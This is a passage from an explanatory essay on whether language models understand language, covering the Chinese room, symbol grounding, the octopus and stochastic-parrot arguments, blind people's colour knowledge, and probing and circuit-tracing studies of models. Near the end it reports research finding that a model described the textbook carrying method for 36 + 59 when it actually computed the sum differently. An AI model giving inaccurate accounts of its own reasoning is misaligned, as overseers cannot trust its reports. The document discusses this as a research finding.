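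Searle aims his argument only at the claim that running the right program is enough for thinking. Even if the argument is sound, a language model could still understand because of something other than its program, such as its history or its connections with the world.

### Running a model by hand

Brinz's volunteer gets through all this in a few months. A real one would take longer. Consider a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To produce a token, the computer multiplies some number by almost every parameter and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations for each parameter, or about 14 billion altogether, ignoring some extra work for attention. A year has about 31.6 million seconds. At one operation a second, without breaks, the time needed is

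14,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 440 years

for a single token. The operator has to process the question as well as the answer, so a question of ten tokens and a reply of five would take about 6,200 years. Training would be far worse. Making one prediction for each of the 11.2 trillion tokens used to train SmolLM3 would take a person several hundred thousand times the age of the universe, before any corrections to the parameters.

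Slowness does not by itself prevent understanding, as Maudlin argued. But the calculation changes the picture Searle gives us, of a room containing only a man, some paper and a book. At a thousand parameters to a page, the book would need 7 million pages to hold this model, and it would take generations of operators to produce the first token. Hardly anyone has a trained intuition about whether such a process could amount to understanding.

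The calculation is also a problem for Harnad's claim that a person can run the program and check for understanding from the inside, because no single person could run enough of it to check. Searle and Harnad can reply that they mean a person with unlimited time and memory. That reply is consistent, but it relies on our intuitions about a being very unlike us.

It does not follow that the system understands. The operators know no Chinese, and a long calculation can be as mindless as a short one. The thought experiment also doesn't need an astronomical number of people. Churchland and Churchland objected to Searle's gym because simulating a brain, with one person for each connection, would take about 10^14 people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. A gym with one person for each parameter of the 7-billion-parameter model would still be absurd, but it would need fewer people than are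 alive today.

### Stored answers and computed ones

Many people probably imagine Searle's rulebook as a list that pairs each input with a reply. That would make the room a version of Block's machine, which looks up each reply in a vast store. If a language model worked like this, we would have little reason to think it understood anything.

It cannot work like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, or about fifteen English words, is

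50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table with an entry for every string would need about a hundred trillion entries per atom. Most of those strings are gibberish, and Block's machine needs only the sensible ones. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^20 strings, about 14 billion for every parameter in the model above, and a paragraph of 100 tokens would have 10^100. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber drew a similar conclusion from physics. In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports calculating how much information a region of space and time can hold and transmit. He found that a machine relying on memorised answers could not pass a conversation test longer than a few seconds.

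A much smaller table is possible but not much use. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values (2024)* proposes a Chinese room in which the man has only a dictionary of common word-transition probabilities, to argue that language models lack causal models of the world and of other people's intentions. If the dictionary covers pairs of neighbouring tokens, it needs 50,000², or 2.5 billion, entries, and would fit easily on a laptop. But the man could use only the last token to choose the next one. He could not reliably say who had eaten the hamburger in a story, since the relevant word might be a page earlier. A table of strings long enough to include that word would be too big to exist. The man's dictionary therefore isn't a fair model of how current systems work, whatever they may lack.

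A model that replies sensibly to new questions must therefore exploit regularities that hold across many different sentences, even if it has also memorised particular passages. This removes the easiest reason for saying that nothing in the system understands, but it gives us no reason to say that something does, because quite stupid programs also exploit regularities. Block describes one by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. We therefore need to know which regularities a system uses, and we cannot work that out from the size of the table.

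### Does a map of meanings defeat Searle?

The American writer Robert Wright thinks language models have already refuted the argument. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he sets consciousness aside and proposes that a system understands if its information processing resembles the processing critical to understanding in a human brain. He finds some of this processing in language models' vectors.

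Wright's example is a map that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. A tiger might be at (10, 10), a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a scorpion at (5, 2). A language model's vectors form a similar map with thousands of dimensions. Wright argues that a word's position on it serves much the same purpose as the features a person would list when asked what a tiger is. Searle's man has no such map in his head, and Wright thinks the manuals don't contain one either, since they only give rules for turning one string into another. A model in training has no manual, so it has to develop something closer to understanding. If Searle objected that the map only relates words to one another, Wright would point to models that can identify an apple through a phone's camera.

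In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Wright stressed that nobody tells the model what words mean. It receives "gibberish symbols", learns to predict more of them, and ends up with a representation of their meanings. He compared training to evolution because both keep changes that improve performance, although the changes in training are not random. In his view, training reverse-engineers some of the brain's built-in functions from human language and other human data.

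Wright argues persuasively that this is very different from a restaurant script. But his map of animals, like the table of hamburgers and violins, is easy to read as a map of meanings partly because the reader already understands the labels. A model's map could record how people write about tigers without connecting the word "tiger" to any actual tiger. Adding cameras helps make that connection, but only if Searle is wrong that they provide just more symbols.

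A deeper problem with the contrast between the model and the room is that Searle never said how his rulebook worked, only that its rules identified symbols by their shapes. If the book produces a native speaker's answers, it cannot be a simple list, so it may well contain a map like the model's. If Searle gave the man a printout of a language model to work from, the man would still not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Wright's map would then be in the man's papers, where defenders of the systems reply always said the understanding might be. Wright's argument is best taken as a better-informed version of that reply, because it adds a reason to credit the whole system with understanding besides the quality of its answers.

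### Chatbots that deny understanding

Asking the system directly does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words and could explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT agreed that it did, and that it lacked genuine comprehension. The encyclopedia calls this paradoxical, since the system seems to understand that it doesn't understand, and adds that such a system would fail Turing's test. It suggests that if developers remove the inconsistency, "real" understanding could become something that no test detects and that makes no difference to how anyone uses language.

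Unlike ChatGPT, Searle's room answers as a native Chinese speaker would, so if someone asked it in Chinese whether it understood Chinese, it would answer yes. Searle would give that answer no weight, so it would be inconsistent to give ChatGPT's denial any. The denial is false if ChatGPT does understand, and it is not testimony about anything if ChatGPT doesn't. Either answer from a language model would have an ordinary explanation, because the training text includes decades of commentary on Searle and developers train models in how to describe themselves.

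### Where the rulebook came from

The commentary on Searle is one example of a more general difference between the room and a language model. In Brinz's story, one box stays in the parcel each morning, and the volunteer checks the new box against it. Brinz doesn't say who filled that box. For a real model, the box holds the next word of a text, usually chosen by a person because of what they meant to say. The resulting rulebook is distilled from the writing of millions of people, most of whom understood what they were writing about.

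Searle's programmers presumably understood Chinese too, but they were writing rules. The diners whose reviews a model learns from complained about burned hamburgers because a restaurant had served them burned hamburgers. If diners were usually happy to pay for burned hamburgers, the reviews would have been different, and so would the parameters of a model trained on those reviews. The hamburgers therefore affect the model's parameters through the diners and what they write.

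The Chinese room is a poor test of whether that chain is enough to give the numbers any meaning, because the man would be just as ignorant of Chinese if the same rulebook had come together by accident.

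## Can word meanings be learned from text alone?

Searle's man speaks English and knows what hamburgers are, so a phrasebook would be enough to start him on Chinese. A language model trained only on text begins with no language. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes a case closer to the model's, in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more symbols, and the learner can keep looking them up indefinitely without learning what any of them means. Harnad considered this difficult. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages, but they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. In Harnad's harder version, the learner has to acquire Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary. He thought this was impossible, and that any program which only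 handles symbols faces much the same task.

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system that sees many horses can learn to detect the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to anything in which it detects them. If it has learned "stripes" the same way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it meets. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features.

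Language models are an odd case for Harnad's argument. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as older programs, whereas Harnad's covered only the older, symbolic kind. Harnad even proposed networks as part of the solution. But the networks he had in mind would receive something like the image of a horse on a retina. A text-only language model receives only arbitrary token numbers, so although it is a network, it can still only relate symbols to other symbols.

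### How few words need grounding?

People learn many words from definitions. An English speaker who understands "glee at another's misfortune" can learn "Schadenfreude" in a few seconds. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), an early paper from Harnad's group, examines how many words a reader must already know before a dictionary can supply the rest. It assumes that the reader has grounded those first words in another way and does not examine how.

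An invented dictionary of five words shows the method:

- "food" is defined with "eat"
- "eat" is defined with "food"
- "animal" is defined with "eat"
- "meat" is defined with "food" and "animal"
- "hamburger" is defined with "meat" and "eat"

No definition uses "hamburger", so we can cross it off without affecting any other word. After that, no remaining definition uses "meat", so we can cross it off too, and then "animal". This leaves "food" and "eat", which are defined in terms of each other. The group calls these two words the dictionary's kernel. A reader who knows neither can't learn them from the dictionary, but knowing either one is enough. For example, a reader who knows "eat" can learn "food" and "animal", then "meat", then "hamburger".

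In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues applied this to four English dictionaries. They ignored words like "if" and "the", which have a grammatical function but no referent, and kept only the first meaning of each remaining word.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set that defines the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
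| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the words analysed. For the two larger dictionaries, the sets found are only close to the smallest possible, because an exact calculation would take too long. Each dictionary has a huge number of equally small sets, all inside its kernel. The words in the kernel tend to be ones that children learn early and adults use often.

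The numbers in the table don't show that a machine could learn a language by linking a thousand words to camera images and learning the rest from definitions. The analysis treats each definition as an unordered collection of words, so "a dog that bites people" and "people that a dog bites" come out the same. It also assumes that a word always has its first listed meaning when it appears in another word's definition, as *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) notes. Definitions are also imprecise, since "a round, red fruit" fits both an apple and a cherry.

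### The castaway's mushrooms

Harnad (2024) discusses language models in *Language Writ Large*, a written dialogue with GPT-4. He warns that the dictionary figures don't describe how children learn, because children ground far more words than the minimum and learn to deal with many kinds of things before they can name any of them.

Harnad gives the example of an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. A castaway alone there has to try them and notice which features go with getting ill, which Harnad calls direct grounding. If an experienced castaway is already there, the newcomer can learn from a description instead, such as "avoid the ones with white gills". This is indirect grounding, and it works only if the newcomer already knows what "white" and "gills" refer to.

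A language model can produce the same description, and a hungry user could act on it. Harnad says the model nevertheless has neither direct nor indirect grounding. A description passes on grounding only to someone who already has other grounded words, and a text-only model has none. Its words are parasitic on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's are on the experience of its lexicographers.

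The argument depends on grounding being built up word by word from direct experience. Harnad admits that it doesn't explain why a system with no grounding should do so well. One of his hunches is that the sentences in a very large body of text might together form patterns that resemble the things they describe, even though a single sentence like "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat. If that is right, it would considerably strengthen his opponents' case, because a system that learns the structure of the text would also learn something about the structure of the world.

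Harnad thinks a robot could pass where a chatbot fails, provided it could do everything a person can do with the things its words name. Searle could not reproduce everything such a robot does by carrying out its program, because seeing and moving are physical processes and not just computation. Many current language models take in images, so they have something like the feature detectors Harnad described in 1990, but that falls well short of meeting his test.

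Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, draw the contrast with the mathematics of sets and relations. A person has two routes to beliefs about the world, experience and reading. The model has only a route that starts from text. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the claims that an ideally well-informed human could draw from reliable writing, and P_AI(h) the claims that a user takes from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

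P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything in the output is something the ideal reader could also have found. Anything else counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get round the grounding problem, without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. The mathematics does not prove this, however. The model has no direct access to the world in their diagram because they drew no arrow for it, and someone who thinks that a camera provides such access would draw a different diagram.

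### An octopus on the cable

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is in *Climbing towards NLU*, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Both work on language and computers. They call everything observable about language its form, including marks on a page, sounds and bytes. They define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker is trying to get across. In symbols,

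M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, so that M consists of pairs (e, i). Understanding an expression e means working back to the intent i. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the intent may be to get someone to close the window, and a window is not a piece of language. Training text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller argue that a system which sees only one side of the relation cannot learn the relation.

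In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to send something similar after long messages of this sort, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller think that A is supplying the meaning here. Later an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks B for advice. A pleasant stock reply won't help this time, and the octopus can't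 offer anything better.

Bender and Koller's argument has failed as a forecast. They gave the bear question to GPT-2, which didn't produce useful advice, and they thought no model trained on form alone could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3 could do simple sums the same year. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written far more about bears than two castaways would in their telegraph messages. But this doesn't affect the definition of meaning. If understanding requires a link to something outside language, useful advice about bears does not establish that the link exists.

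In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub without ever seeing one run, and someone then asks it what a program will output. They think this would be unfair, because the training data leaves out what the programs do. People objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which are code that specifies what result other code should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which they counted as partial grounding.

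This seems too strict. Ordinary writing is full of sentences that work like unit tests, such as "An oculist is an eye-doctor" or "Three plus five is eight". Language models get better at sums even though nobody tells them which sentences these are. The argument about the one-sided relation also has a gap. Intents are among the causes of text, and we can often learn about hidden causes from their effects. Astronomers discovered planets around other stars by measuring how the stars wobble. A model might likewise form internal states that vary with what writers intended, without observing their intents.

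### What the parrot was meant to be

The phrase "stochastic parrots" became the slogan for this view. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper is mostly about the costs and biases of ever larger models, but it also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as when a model samples its next token.

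People have since used the phrase for several different claims: that models copy their training text, that they cannot reason, that their words have no grounding, or that nobody can hold them responsible for what they produce. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. For example, a model that solves new problems is not just copying, but its words could still lack grounding. "Haphazardly" is probably the least defensible word in the original description, because it would suit the dictionary of word-transition probabilities discussed earlier but not a current model.

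Mitchell has since limited the phrase to language models, excluding the wider "AI systems", in a blog post headed "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". She explains that by parroting she meant that a model uses what it has learned to put together short stretches of text likely to follow what came before, not that it repeats text verbatim. She says the phrase was supposed to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language because the two go together in people.

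Bender's position has changed less. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), she argues that readers imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text because human writers always draw on context and knowledge, but that no such mind exists. She blames the companies for encouraging the illusion by having chatbots use "I" and by showing the dots that normally mean someone is typing. Some AI leaders answer that people also repeat what they have heard, so we are stochastic parrots too. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender replies that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and because they want to communicate.

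All this is a good reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding, but it is not an independent reason to think understanding is absent, because readers inclined to see minds everywhere will see a mind whether or not there is one.

### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the assumption that meaning has to start with reference. They defend a conceptual role account, in which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. People can understand words that refer to nothing. Nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, because one cannot exist, but an engineer can explain what it would do, why it is impossible, and why an inventor's design is an example of one. By most standards, that engineer understands the phrase.

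If this is right, knowing that a model learned only from text does not settle whether it grasps meanings. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers have to look at how the model's internal states relate to one another. They think large language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way, though imperfectly. *Understanding AI* (2024) takes a similarly moderate view, treating grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal dimensions. On this view, language models already understand language in an elementary sense.

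The account answers Harnad's demand for a base of grounded words, because meaning could come from the whole network of relations at once. But the relations that make up a word's role have to include inferences, such as that someone who has just eaten a hamburger has eaten food. The fact that "hamburger" often occurs near "ketchup" isn't enough.

Philosophers who defend conceptual roles also disagree about what the roles include. Gilbert Harman included perception and action, so the role of "hamburger" includes the way seeing one leads you to think "hamburger" and wanting one leads you to reach for it. Block called these roles long-armed and contrasted them with short-armed roles, which include only what happens inside the head. He combined short-armed roles with a separate account of reference. A text-only model could at best have the short-armed part of a role, which might be nearly all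 of the role of "perpetual motion machine" but leaves out a fair amount of the role of "hamburger".

### What text reveals in principle

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues turned the dispute about unit tests into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They imagined a learner with generous access to information, able to find out whether any two expressions were equal in a given context. They then asked whether the learner could build representations that preserved which expressions had the same meaning.

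Meanings can be learned from text alone in languages where every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner lists all possible expressions in a fixed order. When it meets a new one, such as "2 + 3", it searches the list in order and uses the first expression with the same value as the representation. "4 + 1" gets the same representation, so the learner has correctly sorted expressions by meaning without any idea that numbers have to do with quantity.

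In other languages, the value of an expression depends on the context, like the value of x in a program or the person "she" refers to in English. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that for these languages the task can be impossible for any algorithm. Two expressions may be equal in every context the learner has checked and differ in a later one. If there are infinitely many contexts, no finite number of checks can rule this out.

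The theorem only limits perfect, guaranteed recovery of meaning. Children learn from a finite number of sentences and have no such guarantee either. So the theorem does not show that text-only models must do badly, or worse than people. The positive result is also limited, because sorting expressions by meaning is not the same as knowing what they refer to.

A second result is about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that an ideal language model's probabilities would contain this information, provided that the writers of its training text avoided saying pointless things. "Maria ate a hamburger" entails "Maria ate something". Writing the second sentence straight after the first tells the reader nothing new, just as writing "Maria ate something" twice does. Let p(xy) be the probability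 of sentence x followed by y, and p(x.) the probability of x followed by the end of the text. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x.) = p(yy) / p(y.).

In words, adding y after x is as pointless as repeating y. The information about meaning comes from the writers, who know what follows from what and leave out what readers can infer.

Two years later, Merrill and another group of colleagues tested this on real models and ordinary sentences. The models' probabilities did reveal entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Contrary to the theory's assumption, writers often state what follows from what they have just written, perhaps because they are explaining it. The models had therefore learned something about meaning from how people write.

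### The same relations, different things

A text-only model could thus learn a good deal about which sentences follow from which. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that these relations would not determine what the sentences are about. A small version of his argument needs only a world that contains Maria and a hamburger.

On the normal reading, "Maria" refers to Maria and "the hamburger" refers to the hamburger. We could instead read "Maria" as referring to the hamburger, "the hamburger" as referring to Maria, and "ate" as meaning "was eaten by". "Maria ate the hamburger" would be true in exactly the same circumstances. If we also swap what "person" and "food" apply to, every other sentence keeps its truth value, and every valid inference stays valid. The same can be done in a larger world with any one-to-one rearrangement of the things in it. A learner who has only the text cannot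 tell these readings apart.

English speakers who say "Maria" are clearly not talking about hamburgers, so something besides relations among words must fix what the words refer to. Many philosophers think it is a history of contact with the things themselves. The argument raises the same problem for a theory of the human mind that relies only on relations inside the head.

Relations between words are much more informative when there is something to match them with. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained one set of word vectors on English text and a separate set on Spanish text. They then looked for a rotation that would align the two sets, without using a dictionary or translated sentences. The top Spanish match was a correct translation for about four in five of the English test words. This somewhat resembles the version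 of Harnad's task that he called difficult, and a machine did it with vectors much simpler than those in current models. But the matches tell you what the Spanish words mean only if you understand English, and someone who understood neither language would learn only which words correspond.

The cognitive scientist Barenholtz gives a similar example in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026). Archaeologists find clay tablets in an unknown script, and someone discovers an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. We would still want to know what the symbols mean. Language models can talk by this kind of prediction, and Barenholtz concludes that language in general works by producing further language, images and actions, without being grounded in external reality. The models' success shows that a system can produce good sentences from relations between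 words alone, but not that people write sentences the same way. If the tablets recorded grain deliveries, the scribes presumably knew what grain was, even if an algorithm could predict what they wrote.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who lack an experience provide some evidence of how much language can convey about it. John Locke thought that nobody could get the idea of a colour from words, and he described a studious blind man who concluded that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Recent research suggests that Locke was right that words can't convey the experience of colour, but that he underestimated how much else there is to know about it.

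In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape and chose the right texture for an animal. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

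Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, which is surprising because the researchers found that colour was the easiest aspect of appearance for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they were instead inferring appearance from what they knew about kinds of animals and where those animals live. For instance, they thought that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

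Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that the inferences might not need much reasoning, because word vectors trained on ordinary text also predict some of these judgements. The two explanations are compatible. Text about bats resembles text about other mammals in some respects and text about birds in others, and a person or a program could use those similarities.

A later study by Kim, Bedny and others, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. The groups also gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented.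 Bedny and colleagues had also asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people how similar various verbs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas directly compared language models to blind people in a 2021 blog post, and Bender (2026) found the same argument in a February 2026 *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues. Bender objects that the comparison dehumanises blind and Deafblind people by likening them to something that is plainly not a person. It also has a scientific problem, because blind people touch fruit, hear traffic, keep pets and talk with others about what is in front of them. When they learn about yellow from conversation, they already know what bananas are. In Harnad's terms, this is indirect grounding with a very broad base, so studies of blind people cannot show what someone could learn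 with no base.

### Models that rate roses

A language model trained only on text comes closer to that condition. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 English words. They compared the models' ratings with those people had already given in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The ratings included how emotionally arousing a word is, how strongly people experience the thing by smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

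The models agreed with people most on features that have little to do with the senses or the body, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones. The models that had also learned from images were closer to people on features related to vision. These results fit the idea that some parts of human experience can be learned from text better than others. But the models trained on images also differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. All four models are also several generations old, and the gaps may be larger or smaller in current ones.

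A different test gave more encouraging results for text. Raja Marjieh, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations were (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 2024). The models' answers correlated with people's judgements in all six areas, and their colour judgements reproduced the colour wheel. Training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage for colour. However, the researchers identified colours by the codes that web designers use, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could partly judge similarity by comparing the digits.

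The two studies measured different things. Many books on painting say that orange lies between red and yellow, but hardly anyone has written down how much you use your feet when dealing with a ladder, although most people could say if asked. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues found the same kind of gap between what people know and what they write about colour. They collected people's judgements of the usual colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours mentioned in text and with the predictions of the language models of the time. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's judgements. Text is misleading because writers seldom mention the obvious, so they are more likely to mention the colour of a banana when it is green.

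Blind people do worst on color, the feature that is easiest to describe, perhaps partly because sighted people rarely see a need to say that bananas are yellow. A much larger body of training text will eventually include that sentence, and a model trained on photographs can learn the color without it. But no amount of extra text would have taught Locke's blind man what it is like to see yellow.

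## Do language models represent more than which words go together?

The studies of colours and roses compared models' answers with people's. Very different processes can produce similar answers, so other researchers have examined the vectors that a network computes while producing its answer. They want to know whether these vectors represent only which words tend to occur together, or also the situation that the words describe, as a world model would.

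### Reading the vectors and changing them

A probe is a small program that reads a fact off a network's vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network trained on a board game keeps a record of which squares are occupied. She runs it on thousands of games, saves the vectors, and labels each one according to whether a particular square was occupied at that point. She then trains the probe to predict the label from the vector and tests it on new games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

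score = w · x + b

where x is the vector, w is a list of weights with one weight for each entry, and b is a constant. A positive score means "occupied". With an invented vector (4, 1, 2), weights (0.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe reports that the square is occupied.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the vector, but the network may not use it. Similarly, an engineer could probably estimate how many people are eating in a restaurant from its electricity meter, but changing the reading would not change what the kitchen serves. A complicated probe may also compute the fact itself from other information in the vector. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

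An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the vector partway through the computation and observes the output. Lowering the first entry of the invented vector from 4 to 1 changes the score to −0.5, which the probe classifies as an empty square. If the network then chooses moves that would be right for an empty square, it was relying on the information the probe had found. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, just as getting different meals after altering the waiters' order slips would show that the kitchen reads them.

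### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player board game with 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show a disc's current colour, because the disc may have changed several times since a player placed it.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT network to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. It was not told that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that the game had rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games it had not seen, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. The error rate was 5.17 per cent for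 a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, or about one of the board's 64 squares. On an untrained network, the same probes got at least 25 per cent wrong, or sixteen squares.

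For the intervention, the researchers took 2,000 positions and adjusted the network's vectors until the probe's output changed for one chosen square. They had to repeat the adjustment over several layers because later layers otherwise restored information about the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. For the half of the positions that can occur in a real game, the predictions for the original board would have averaged 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. The other half can never occur in a real game, so the network could not have learned from examples what to do there, but the average still fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

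*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, explained why the linear probes had done poorly. Those probes had been trained to tell whether each disc was black or white. When linear probes were trained to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, they could read the whole board almost perfectly. The network plays both sides, so a record of "mine" and "yours" is more useful to it than a record of colours. Converting that record into colours requires reversing the answer after every move, which a linear probe can't do because it can only add up contributions.

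In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported recovering the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of it.

According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, later work found that the network updates its record of the board using many narrow rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Nanda and his colleagues also found that the network seemed to rely less on this record near the end of a game, when few moves remain and simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

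### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied related methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Individual numbers inside such a model rarely have a clear meaning, because each helps represent many things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They could often label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the passages that activate it. They then traced which features activated which others.

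Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could do this by association, since texts that mention Dallas and a capital often mention Austin too. The tracing suggested that the model did take a shortcut of this kind, but that it also took a second route, first from Dallas to Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

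To test the second route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, it named other state capitals. An association between Dallas and Austin would not explain either result.

They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as the multilingual part of the process, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using, although the replacements had to be six times their usual strength. Much of the processing is therefore not specific to any one language, though English keeps some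 advantages as a default. This doesn't show that the features refer to anything outside language. The English and Spanish word vectors described earlier also lined up, simply because the two languages have similar patterns of relations.

Another feature becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It contributes to the answer for 36 + 59, and it also becomes active in citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. A feature used in both tasks represents something more general than the words around either one.

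To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the size of the answer and separately works out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. So a model's account of how it works something out is unreliable even for arithmetic, which is another reason to discount what chatbots say about whether they understand.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network only approximates the model. The results show that a language model can work through intermediate steps, but not how often it does. In their July 2026 review, Keller and Eisenmann likewise conclude that symbol-like intermediate representations have emerged in language models. They also judge that methods for explaining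 models are still far from accounting for everything the models do.

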